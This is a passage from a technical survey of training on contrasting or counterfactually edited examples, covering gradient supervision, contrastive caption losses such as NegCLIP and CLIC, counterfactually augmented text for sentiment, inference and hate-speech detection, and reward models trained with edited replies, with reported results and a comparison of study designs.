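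This loss does not depend on which examples are paired, and random shuffling usually puts the two members of a pair in different batches. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) make this point in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, where they trained a sentiment model on 3,414 original and edited film reviews. With batches of 32, an edited review would share a batch with its original less than 1% of the time. Joshi and He's linear model doesn't need the pairing information, because spurious words lose their weight as long as the whole dataset is balanced. But a neural network can memorize the two reviews separately and never learn that a few words account for the difference in their labels.

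A training procedure that keeps track of the pairs can use them directly. It should push the model's outputs for the two examples apart when the edit changes the label and keep them close when it doesn't.

### Aligning the model's gradient with the edit

Teney and colleagues use label-changing pairs in a method called gradient supervision. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input is a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Let $x_i$ be the vector that represents a negative review and $x_j$ the vector for its positive version. Moving from $x_i$ to $x_j$ should raise the model's score for "positive", so the gradient at $x_i$, written $g_i$, should point the same way. The method adds a loss for any difference in direction:

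$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)}{\|g_i\|\,\|x_j - x_i\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss runs from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

Gradient supervision raised accuracy on edited film reviews to 91.2%, from 88.7% with edited training data alone. It also raised accuracy on reviews from other sources, for example from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp. When Teney and colleagues paired the reviews at random, accuracy on film reviews fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, so the gain depended on the true pairs. Results on questions about images were less consistent. On a test with different language patterns from the training data, the method raised a strong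 model's accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8% but slightly lowered a weaker model's accuracy.

These were small models. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient supervision on pretrained language models. Compared with ordinary training on the same edits, it raised average accuracy on four out-of-domain sentiment tests from 86.3% to 86.6% for BERT and from 87.7% to 88.2% for RoBERTa, but lowered it from 88.1% to 86.2% for T5.

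The method may also make incomplete edits more harmful. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so aligning it perfectly with an edit would give zero weight to every feature the editor left unchanged.

### One pair under two losses

A contrastive loss compares a model's scores with each other. Suppose a model scores how well each of two captions fits a photograph of a dog chasing a cat. The correct caption, "The dog is chasing a cat", has score $s^+$, and the wrong one, "The cat is chasing a dog", has score $s^-$.

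To use cross-entropy, we can treat the captions as two separate yes-or-no questions and turn each score $s$ into a probability of a match, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The contrastive loss instead makes the two captions compete:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}}$$

The table shows both losses for three invented pairs of scores.

| Correct caption's score | Wrong caption's score | Cross-entropy, correct caption | Cross-entropy, wrong caption | Contrastive loss |
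|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| −1 | −2 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.02 |

In the first row, the model accepts both captions, and nearly all the cross-entropy comes from the wrong one. Subtracting 5 from both scores gives the second row, where the model rejects both captions and most of the cross-entropy comes from the correct one. The contrastive loss is unchanged because it depends only on the difference between the scores. In the third row, the difference has grown to 4 and the contrastive loss is almost zero, although the model still gives the wrong caption a 73% probability of matching.

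The contrastive loss trains a model to rank the two captions correctly but doesn't determine the threshold for accepting a caption. Ranking is enough for a search engine, but a classifier also needs the threshold, which is one reason to combine the two losses.

### Hard negatives in a batch of captions

CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, trains on a contrastive loss that compares each image's own caption with all the other captions in the batch, and each caption's own image with all the other images. Most of these alternatives are easy to reject. If the correct caption scores 4 and an unrelated one scores −2, the loss for the two is only 0.002. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that CLIP's standard training therefore needs very large batches, such as 32,768 pairs, to supply enough varied alternatives.

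Even a large batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can achieve a low contrastive loss without learning relations such as who is chasing whom. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in captions and found that most models matched them to images nearly as well as before.

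Their remedy, NegCLIP, adds a hard negative for every caption by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. It also adds images that closely resemble those already in the batch. For image $x_i$ with caption $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,\,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x_i,\,y_j)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x_i,\,y_j^-)}}$$

where $s(x, y)$ is the similarity score of an image and a caption, and $y_j^-$ is the altered version of caption $y_j$. The altered captions have no images of their own, so the loss for matching captions to images leaves them out.

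After this training, CLIP's accuracy at telling "X relation Y" from "Y relation X" rose from 63% to 81%, and its accuracy at attaching attributes to the right objects rose from 62% to 71%. It chose the correctly ordered caption from five versions 86% of the time, up from 46%. However, the tests rearranged words in much the same way as the training edits did.

Many easy negatives can also weaken the training signal from a hard one. The loss pushes down a wrong caption's score in proportion to that caption's share of the denominator. With only the correct caption and the hard negative, scored 4 and 3 as before, the hard negative's share is 27%. Adding 1,000 unrelated captions that score −2 each reduces it to 10%. In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) therefore give the hard negative a separate two-caption loss, the same as in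 the worked example.

Their method, CLIC, combines the two aims. It joins two images side by side and gives the result a two-sentence caption. Swapping a word in one sentence with a word in the other makes a wrong caption, which should score lower than the correct one. Reversing the order of the sentences leaves the caption correct, so a further loss term penalizes distance between the text embeddings of the two versions.

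Peleg and colleagues tested CLIC on a benchmark in which both a correct caption and its paraphrase must score higher than a wrong caption. When the wrong caption was made by swapping words, the original CLIP succeeded 45.7% of the time and the best version of CLIC 61.5%. An earlier method that trained on hard negatives succeeded only 32.2% of the time, so learning to reject small changes can make a model worse at accepting harmless ones. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) also found this.

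### Keeping paraphrases together

When an edit preserves the label, a contrastive loss can train the model to represent both members of the pair similarly. Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) did this for questions about images in *Contrast and Classify*, using a method called ConClaT. They paraphrased each question by translating it into another language and back, and kept three paraphrases that were close in meaning to the original. For example, "What is in the basket?" became "What is contained in the basket?"

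The model turns each image and question into a vector $z$. For example $i$, the positives $p$ are all the examples in the batch with the same answer, including paraphrases. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{\sum_p \alpha_{ip}} \sum_p \alpha_{ip} \log \frac{e^{\Phi(z_i, z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\Phi(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\Phi$ is cosine similarity and $k$ runs over every other example in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The weight $\alpha_{ip}$ is 1 for an ordinary positive and larger for a paraphrase, because a batch may contain many questions with the same answer but only one paraphrase.

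Each batch includes negatives that are hard to separate from the original, such as a different question about the same image or a similar question with a different answer. Training alternates between the contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

The main measure was the share of questions for which the model got at least partial credit on the original and all three human-written paraphrases. This is contrast consistency for label-preserving edits, except that partial credit counts as correct. The share was 51.8% without paraphrases in training, 52.4% when Kant and colleagues added them to cross-entropy training, and 54.0% with ConClaT. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 66.3% with cross-entropy and paraphrases, and 67.0% with ConClaT. Using only random negatives gave a consistency of 53.4%, so most of the small gain did not require carefully chosen negatives. Training on the contrastive loss first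 and cross-entropy afterward gave only 49.2%.

Qiu and colleagues apply a similar combination to label-changing edits of text. Their method, PairCFR, keeps each original and its edited versions in the same batch. The contrastive loss treats texts with the same label as positives and all others, including the original's edited versions, as negatives. An original and its edit differ only in the edited words, but other negatives differ throughout, so comparing against them can train the model to use the rest of the text too. The table shows average out-of-domain accuracy in percent, separating the effect of keeping the pairs together from that of the contrastive loss.

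| Training on edited data | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, shuffled | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Cross-entropy, pairs together | 86.6 | 87.8 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Both losses, shuffled | 87.2 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Both losses, pairs together | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

Both changes helped, but some of the benefit depends little on edits. RoBERTa reached 89.3% on sentiment and 65.9% on inference when it was trained with a contrastive loss that used translated paraphrases of ordinary examples and no label-changing edits.

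### Training on the worst edits

Another approach is to generate several edits of each example and train on those that the model currently handles worst. Gokhale, Chaudhary and colleagues (2021) do this in *Semantically Distributed Robust Optimization for Vision-and-Language Inference*, known as SDRO. The task is to decide whether a sentence about images or a video is true. Thirteen kinds of automatic edit either preserve the sentence's meaning, for example by replacing "bigger" with "larger", or are supposed to reverse it, for example by adding "not". The aim is to minimize

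$$\max_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x_g), y_g)\bigr]$$

where $G$ is the set of edit types, $x_g$ is an input after edit $g$, $y_g$ is its label, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. In other words, the model should do as well as possible on its worst type of edit.

After each pass through the data, the procedure replaces a random part of it (20% for NLVR2) with edited examples. The sample-wise version picks the edit with the highest loss for each example. This can fill the training set with one difficult type of edit, such as negation, so the group-wise version takes an equal number of high-loss examples from every type. This differs from the formula, which considers only the worst type.

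The table shows accuracy in percent on NLVR2 for VILLA, the best model on that dataset at the time.

| Training | Ordinary test | Meaning-preserving edits | Meaning-reversing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 78.4 | 73.2 | 34.2 |
| Edits simply added | 78.3 | 72.1 | 84.4 |
| Sample-wise SDRO | 79.2 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Group-wise SDRO | 79.4 | 68.7 | 84.5 |

SDRO raised ordinary accuracy by about a point. Averaging the model's predictions over a test sentence and its edits, after flipping the predictions for reversed sentences, raised it further to 82.2%. But nearly all the improvement on reversed sentences came from adding edits rather than from SDRO, which made the model worse on edits that preserve meaning.

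Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Human raters gave the meaning-preserving edits an average quality score of 90.5% and the meaning-reversing edits 79.5%. Changing "three bowls" to "eleven bowls" makes a true sentence false, but a false sentence will usually stay false, so the reversed label is wrong. A model that answers such an example correctly gets a high loss, so a search for the edits with the highest loss tends to select mislabeled examples.

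The edits also introduced shortcuts. On the video dataset VIOLIN, a model trained with group-wise SDRO correctly judged 75% of the reversed sentences even when the video was blanked out, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Choosing the image that fits an answer

All these methods fix the input and train the model's output. Another option is to fix the question and answer and train the model to choose the input that supports them. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021) describes a related idea for text, in which closely contrasting questions or answers compete with each other. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses competing images in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely.

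Their 7,000 image pairs come from two sources, and about 700 of them are pairs of natural photographs. For these, GPT 5.4 proposes an edit that would change the answer to a question, and an image generator, Nano Banana 2, makes the edit. GPT 5.4 then rejects results with visible flaws, a change of overall style, or changes outside the relevant region, which removes about 65% of 2,000 candidates.

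Editing often breaks charts and geometric diagrams, so the other 6,300 pairs consist of existing images with the same question but different answers. Their embeddings must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. GPT 5.4 removes unrelated images and annotation errors from more than 200,000 candidates. In both pipelines, the researchers review cases that the model marks as uncertain. The pairs of existing images make up nine tenths of the total, and the two images in a pair may differ in more than the detail that changes the answer.

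During training, the model receives the question, the answer and both images in random order, and must choose the image that fits. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the correct option letter minus its score for the wrong one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{clip}(\Delta,\,-c,\,c)}}$$

Without the clipping, this is the two-caption loss from the worked example, with images in place of captions. Clipping limits $\Delta$ to the range from $-c$ to $c$, so pairs that the model already separates well or gets badly wrong have no effect.

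Xu and colleagues compute this loss directly from the scores, without sampling an answer, although they describe the model as rewarded for the right choice. They add the loss, with a small weight, to GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to an ordinary question, and training favors those whose reward is above the group's average. In their setup, an answer earns a reward if it exactly matches the correct one.

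The table shows average scores on twelve visual question-answering benchmarks. The plain GRPO model trained on 45,000 ordinary questions, and the new method used 38,000 ordinary questions plus the 7,000 pairs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 58.3 |
| GRPO | 51.4 | 64.1 |
| Supervised training on the choices, then GRPO | 51.5 | 63.9 |
| GRPO with a reward for the right choice | 51.8 | 64.3 |
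| GRPO with the context-aware loss | 53.4 | 65.7 |

The new loss beat plain GRPO on every benchmark for both models, by 2.0 and 1.6 points on average. In coding, where the pairs were records of an agent's work instead of images, it raised the share of software issues one model solved from 28.0% to 30.2%. Supervised training on the same choices cut that share to 6.4%, apparently because training on one-letter answers made the model worse at long tasks.

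Traces of image editing are unlikely to explain the gains, since the twelve benchmarks use single, unedited images. It is less certain how much training the model to choose between images matters. The paper's summary describes the comparison methods as ordinary training on the same images, but according to its detailed account, both also train the model to make this choice. A more direct comparison would train the model to answer the question about each image separately.

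## Does training on edited text make text classifiers more robust?

Adding edited text to a training set usually improves a classifier, but so does adding almost any correctly labeled text. To find out whether the editing matters, researchers have to compare edits with the same number of ordinary examples, or with as many as the same money would buy. They also need test data from a source that is no more similar to one training set than to the other. The studies that come closest to meeting these conditions have reached different conclusions, partly because they cover different tasks.

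### The first large collection of edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers 65 cents for each edit. Workers editing film reviews had to reverse the opinion, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", and another changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Two workers edited each review, and both changed only about a quarter of the places that at least one of them changed. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, but the final dataset keeps only one reversed version of each of its 1,707 training reviews.

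For SNLI, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. With four edits of each seed example, the training set came to about 8,300 pairs. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after training on this set and on ordinary SNLI data.

| Training data | Original tests | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | All edited tests |
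|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 ordinary examples | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

Compared with the same amount of ordinary training data, the edited data raised accuracy by 11.7 points on edited tests and lowered it by 4.3 on original ones. Most of the gain came from tests with edited premises, where a model can't rely on the hypothesis alone. The edits also made the hypothesis alone less useful for predicting the label. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the original tests after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, and 44.0% after training on the mixed set.

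But the edited tests favor the edited training data. The same pool of workers wrote both under the same instructions, so the tests are i.i.d. only for the edited training set. Training on the large ordinary set also gave better results on edited hypotheses than training on the mixed set, so models could learn some of what the edits taught from enough ordinary examples.

The film reviews provide better evidence, because Kaushik and colleagues also tested those classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. They trained five types of classifier on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or a mix of original and edited. The mix gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Some of the simpler classifiers gained much more. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate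 evidence, went from 66.9% to 82.6% on Amazon.

### Can a model tell which texts people edited?

A classifier that can recognize edited text can keep relying on shortcuts, for example by treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review in original text and of a positive review in edited text. To check whether edited text is recognizable, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell it apart from original text. On film reviews, BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On SNLI, it scored 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, compared with 66.7% for always giving the more common answer.

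The SNLI edits are hard to detect, but the film review edits leave clear traces. Results on other sources suggest that the sentiment classifiers made little use of these traces. The Yelp reviews and tweets were unedited, so a classifier that kept its old shortcuts for unedited text should have done no better on them than one trained only on the original reviews.

### What an edit costs

Two training sets of the same size may differ in cost. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this with yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. Crowd workers wrote several versions of each question by changing up to four words, usually to reverse the answer. After other workers checked the answers, the dataset had 17,000 questions based on 4,000 original questions.

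Suppose a new question costs one unit and an edit costs a fraction $r$ of that. If each seed and its edits form a group of $c$ questions, a budget of $b$ units pays for

$$C = \frac{b}{1 + (c-1)r}$$

groups. With a budget of 1,500 and no edits, that is 1,500 questions. With groups of four and edits at a third of the price, each group costs two units, so the same budget buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

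Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on datasets of different compositions. They tested each model on ordinary BoolQ questions, the 339 questions in the expert-written BoolQ contrast set, and 260 yes-or-no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. When edits cost a third as much as new questions, the edited dataset did about 10% better on the contrast set and 5% better on MultiRC. They conclude that edits are worth buying at up to 60% of the price of a new question. At that price, they report gains of 9% on the contrast set and 4.5% (about a dozen questions) on MultiRC, although the caption of their graph gives a range of 3 to 5%.

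When edits cost as much as new questions, the advantage mostly disappeared. On two of the three tests, models did equally well whether the 3,700 training questions were all separate or came in 951 groups of about four. Most of the benefit when edits are cheaper therefore seems to come from having more data. The workers also kept editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer, so some of the edits may have helped because they were difficult rather than because they were small.

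The one-third price is also partly a guess. Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question, but they did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost and assumed a typical price of 60 cents. The ratio could easily differ for other tasks. Film reviews with star ratings already exist in large numbers, so another original review costs almost nothing, while an edit cost Kaushik and colleagues 65 cents. They also trained classifiers on 19,000 original reviews, which would be a fairer comparison on cost, but on text from other sources they tested only the classifiers trained on sets of 3,400.

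### The negative result on inference

The gains on film reviews did not carry over to natural language inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the 8,300 SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected with five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They trained RoBERTa 20 times on each set, with different settings, and tested it out of domain, on MNLI.

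Judging by the median run, adding edited examples to the 1,700 seed examples helped, but adding ordinary examples helped just as much.

One likely reason is that an edited text repeats most of the original's wording. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of words in each training set.

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 originals and edits | 1,700 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
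| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edited set has about 70% as many distinct sequences as the ordinary set of the same size. Models trained on the two sets still performed equally well on MNLI, so each distinct sequence in the edited set may have been more useful, but only enough to make up for the repetition.

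Huang and colleagues also tested their models on two collections of challenge examples, which cover antonyms, numbers, spelling errors and other difficulties. The two large training sets gave similar results on most categories. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. On this test, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on the ordinary data, or even on the seeds alone. The edits had evidently strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, an effect that Joshi and He later measured directly.

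Huang and colleagues assume, citing earlier work, that writing a new inference example takes about as long as editing one. If so, equal numbers of new and edited examples take about the same time to produce, and there is no reason to collect edits as training data.

### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, extended the comparison to detecting sexism and hate speech. In one edit, replacing "Females" with "AI" stops "Females should not commentate on sport" from being sexist. They kept the training set the same size and replaced half of the original examples with edited ones. For sexism, they could replace only a quarter, because nobody had edited harmless posts to make them sexist.

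The table shows results for BERT in macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight.

| Task | Same source, ordinary data | Same source, with edits | New source, ordinary data | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On all three tasks, training on the edits lowered the score on the original source and raised it on a new one. We would expect this if the edits had weakened shortcuts that work only in the original dataset. The gain on the new source is large for sexism and modest for the other two tasks. On sentiment, a simple word-based classifier gained far more than BERT, rising from 0.58 to 0.74 on the new source. The simpler classifiers had also gained more than BERT in the earlier film review tests.

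Sen and colleagues also tested the classifiers on a kind of edit that was in neither training set, replacing words with synonyms so that the label stays the same. They conclude that training on label-changing edits neither helped nor hurt. That is a fair description of the results for sentiment and sexism, but for hate speech, the score of the classifier trained on edits fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while the other classifier's fell from 0.98 to 0.96.

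An average score can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes a classifier makes. Many of the edits add or remove words for groups of people, so a classifier may learn to treat these words as signs of abuse. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* on posts that mention such groups, some abusive and some harmless. The next table gives BERT's error rates on these posts in percent.

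| Task | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ordinary | 16 | 64 |
| Sexism | With edits | 37 | 33 |
| Hate speech | Ordinary | 36 | 44 |
| Hate speech | With edits | 43 | 24 |

The classifiers trained on edits flagged more posts of both kinds. The edits reduced the average of the two error rates from 40% to 35% for sexism and from 40% to about 34% for hate speech. So these classifiers were somewhat better at telling the posts apart, but they also flagged posts more readily. Raising the threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the classifiers would then miss more abuse. False alarms matter for moderation because people who report abuse, or describe their own experience of it, often use the same words as the abusers.

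However, training on the edits reduced BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. Many of the cases it newly got right were friendly statements, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, which probably helped with such cases. Sen and colleagues found that false alarms on HateCheck were highest when they trained only on edits that changed words for groups of people. Using a mixture of edit types lowered them without reducing the overall score.

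### Human edits against machine edits

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with edits by Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They again used equal amounts of training data, but this time tested on three other datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, plus HateCheck. Human edits gave the best average results for hate speech, while a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to human ones, but those by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were much less useful.

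The main problem was that many machine edits did not change the label. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalization. The researchers had assumed that every edit reversed the label, then checked this by reading 100 edits from each program for each task. In all, 57% of the machine edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had the wrong label. Even ChatGPT failed to reverse the label 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech.

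ChatGPT also changed more words in its hate speech edits, 14.5 on average, compared with 6.7 for people and fewer than three for the other two programs. A larger edit is more likely to remove the abuse, but it makes a less exact contrast with the original.

People had checked the human edits and removed the invalid ones, but Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked, since the point of automation is to avoid manual work. The comparison therefore doesn't quite test who writes better edits, and we don't know how well ChatGPT's edits would have done with correct labels. Newer models should fail less often, although iFlip's mixed results on SNLI show that generating inference edits was still difficult for small models in 2026.

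### Training and testing on one contrast set

Some of the largest reported gains come from a much weaker kind of test, in which the model is trained and tested on parts of the same contrast set. In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, Petrov (2025) trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model, on the full SNLI dataset. It scored 89.8% on the ordinary test set and 74.9% on a contrast set of 14,363 examples, which a program had made by applying linguistic rules to SNLI. After further training on 20% of the contrast set, the model scored 90.7% on the remaining 80% and 89.3% on ordinary examples.

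The same rules generated the training and test parts of the contrast set, so the model could improve by learning what those rules do. For example, if one rule replaces a word with its opposite and the new label is always "contradiction", a model could learn that pattern from a few hundred edits and recognize it in the test part without getting better at inference in general. The improvement leveled off after about 1,500 training examples, as we would expect if there were only a few patterns to learn. If the split was random, edits of the same seed may also be in both parts.

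The model may even have learned some of the program's mistakes. In Petrov's own example, the premise is that friends are hiking up a rocky mountain trail, and the edited hypothesis is that people are hiking on a forest trail. The label is "contradiction", but a mountain trail can run through a forest, so "neutral" would be a better answer. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" here will score higher without understanding the sentences any better.

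Petrov examined errors by hand and found that fewer involved word overlap or negation after the extra training. But this comparison used only 20 errors from before the training and 20 from after, all from the same contrast set. Testing the model on human-written edits, or on MNLI, would have shown whether it had learned anything more general.

### Newer work with larger language models

Studies from 2026 use larger models to write the edits, but they do not all control for the amount of data. *Macro* (2026) describes a way to train a language model to write better edits in many languages, and tests these edits as additional training data for topic classification. Adding them improved accuracy on both datasets, while adding edits from another method lowered it by 0.8% on one and 2.2% on the other, so a larger training set does not help if the edits are poor. But the comparison was with training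 on the original data alone, and the test data came from the same source, so the gains may only reflect the extra examples. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that training on machine edits generally improved accuracy on human-edited topic examples in every language tested. Because those test examples were also edited, the gain may not extend to ordinary text from a new source.

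Reward models are now also trained with small edits. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to give replies people prefer. The reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same question, where a person or another model has judged one reply to be better. It is therefore a kind of classifier, and its shortcuts are well known. For instance, the preferred replies in the training data are often longer or have more formatting, so the model may give higher scores to long or heavily formatted replies even when they are no better.

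Edited pairs can be made by improving a weak text or by damaging a good one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a method in which a language model improves a weak reply with as few changes as possible, and the pair is then used to train a chatbot directly. In programming, damaging a good answer is easier. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a dataset whose creators put bugs into working programs. They also removed comments about errors, because these would have revealed the faulty version without the code being read.

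The most detailed test of such edits is by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 pairs of replies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites replies to make them better or worse in one of these respects. The method also takes pairs of replies and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither reply is now any use, so the label is a tie, and a preference for the longer or better formatted one counts as an error. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the loss for a tie is

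$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal.

The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original, so comparing it only with the original data would be unfair. Srivastava and colleagues also tested RRM, an older method that adds a similar number of pairs by borrowing replies from other questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RewardBench is a standard benchmark from other sources, and reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change the answer, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

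| Training data | Same source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome, edits by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Crome, edits by Gemma-3-27B | – | 85.2 | 67.9 |

Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench and 8.0 on reWordBench, even though none of its training edits imitated the changes in reWordBench. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, the advantage shrank to about 2.6 and 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues take this result as a sign that the method does not merely pass on the larger model's knowledge. But the drop suggests that some of the gain comes from that knowledge, which RRM's borrowed replies do not contain. With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench was only 1.1 points, and it did worse on the difficult chat questions.

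Training on quality edits without tied pairs worked less well than every version that included ties. This agrees with the earlier evidence that label-changing edits alone can make a model react to differences that don't matter.

Edits can also be used to weight existing training examples rather than to add new ones. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to rewrite the preferred reply in each training pair, changing its formatting, length or tone but not its content. During training, the program measures how much the rewriting changes the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. If the gap changes a lot, the model's preference is probably based on style, so the program gives that pair less weight.

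With the same training pairs, this weighting raised accuracy on RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, from 69.0% to 73.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.2% to 74.2% for Qwen3-8B. On the hardest questions, where style is a poor guide to quality, the gains were 8.7 and 4.6 points. When Liu and colleagues instead set the weights once before training, accuracy fell to 66.4%, below the result without weighting. The main comparison is with ordinary training, so we can't tell whether the same rewritten replies would have been more useful as extra training pairs.

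### Which studies make a fair comparison

A fair test would compare edited training data with two ordinary training sets, one with the same number of examples and one that cost the same to make. The test data should come from a new source, and some of it should contain kinds of edit that were not in training. The table shows how far the main studies meet these four conditions.

| Study | Same number | Same cost | New source | Unseen edits |
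|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues, film reviews | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kaushik and colleagues, SNLI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Khashabi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at an assumed price | Yes | Partly (expert edits) |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Only if edits take as long as new examples | Yes | Yes |
| Sen and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sen and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly (HateCheck) |
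| Petrov | No | No | No | No |
| *Macro* | No | No | No | No |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Against RRM only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The studies by Khashabi and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues come closest to a full test, and neither found a general advantage for edited data when training sets were the same size. The studies of sentiment, sexism and hate speech did find an advantage with training sets of equal size and test text from new sources, but they did not match the cost of producing the data.

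The difference between tasks fits Joshi and He's linear model. The label of a film review or an abusive post depends mostly on a fairly small set of words, so editors can cover much of that set. In inference, the label can depend on almost any detail of either sentence, and a few thousand edits will miss most of those details.

Repetition could also explain the difference, since the SNLI training set has four edits for every seed and the film set has one. However, the BoolQ experiment varied the amount of repetition, and on two of its three tests, training on groups of four worked as well as training on separate questions. Nobody has run the same experiment on inference, with one edit for each of several thousand seeds.

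## Does training on contrasting pairs make vision-language models more robust?

As with text, vision-language models improve most on tests made the same way as their training pairs. Much of the improvement disappears when researchers write the wrong captions more carefully, reword the correct ones, or edit the image as well. In the most detailed study so far, a model trained on pairs of questions learned to judge whether one object is above or below another, but it was worse at questions about what is missing from a picture and at comparing two pictures.

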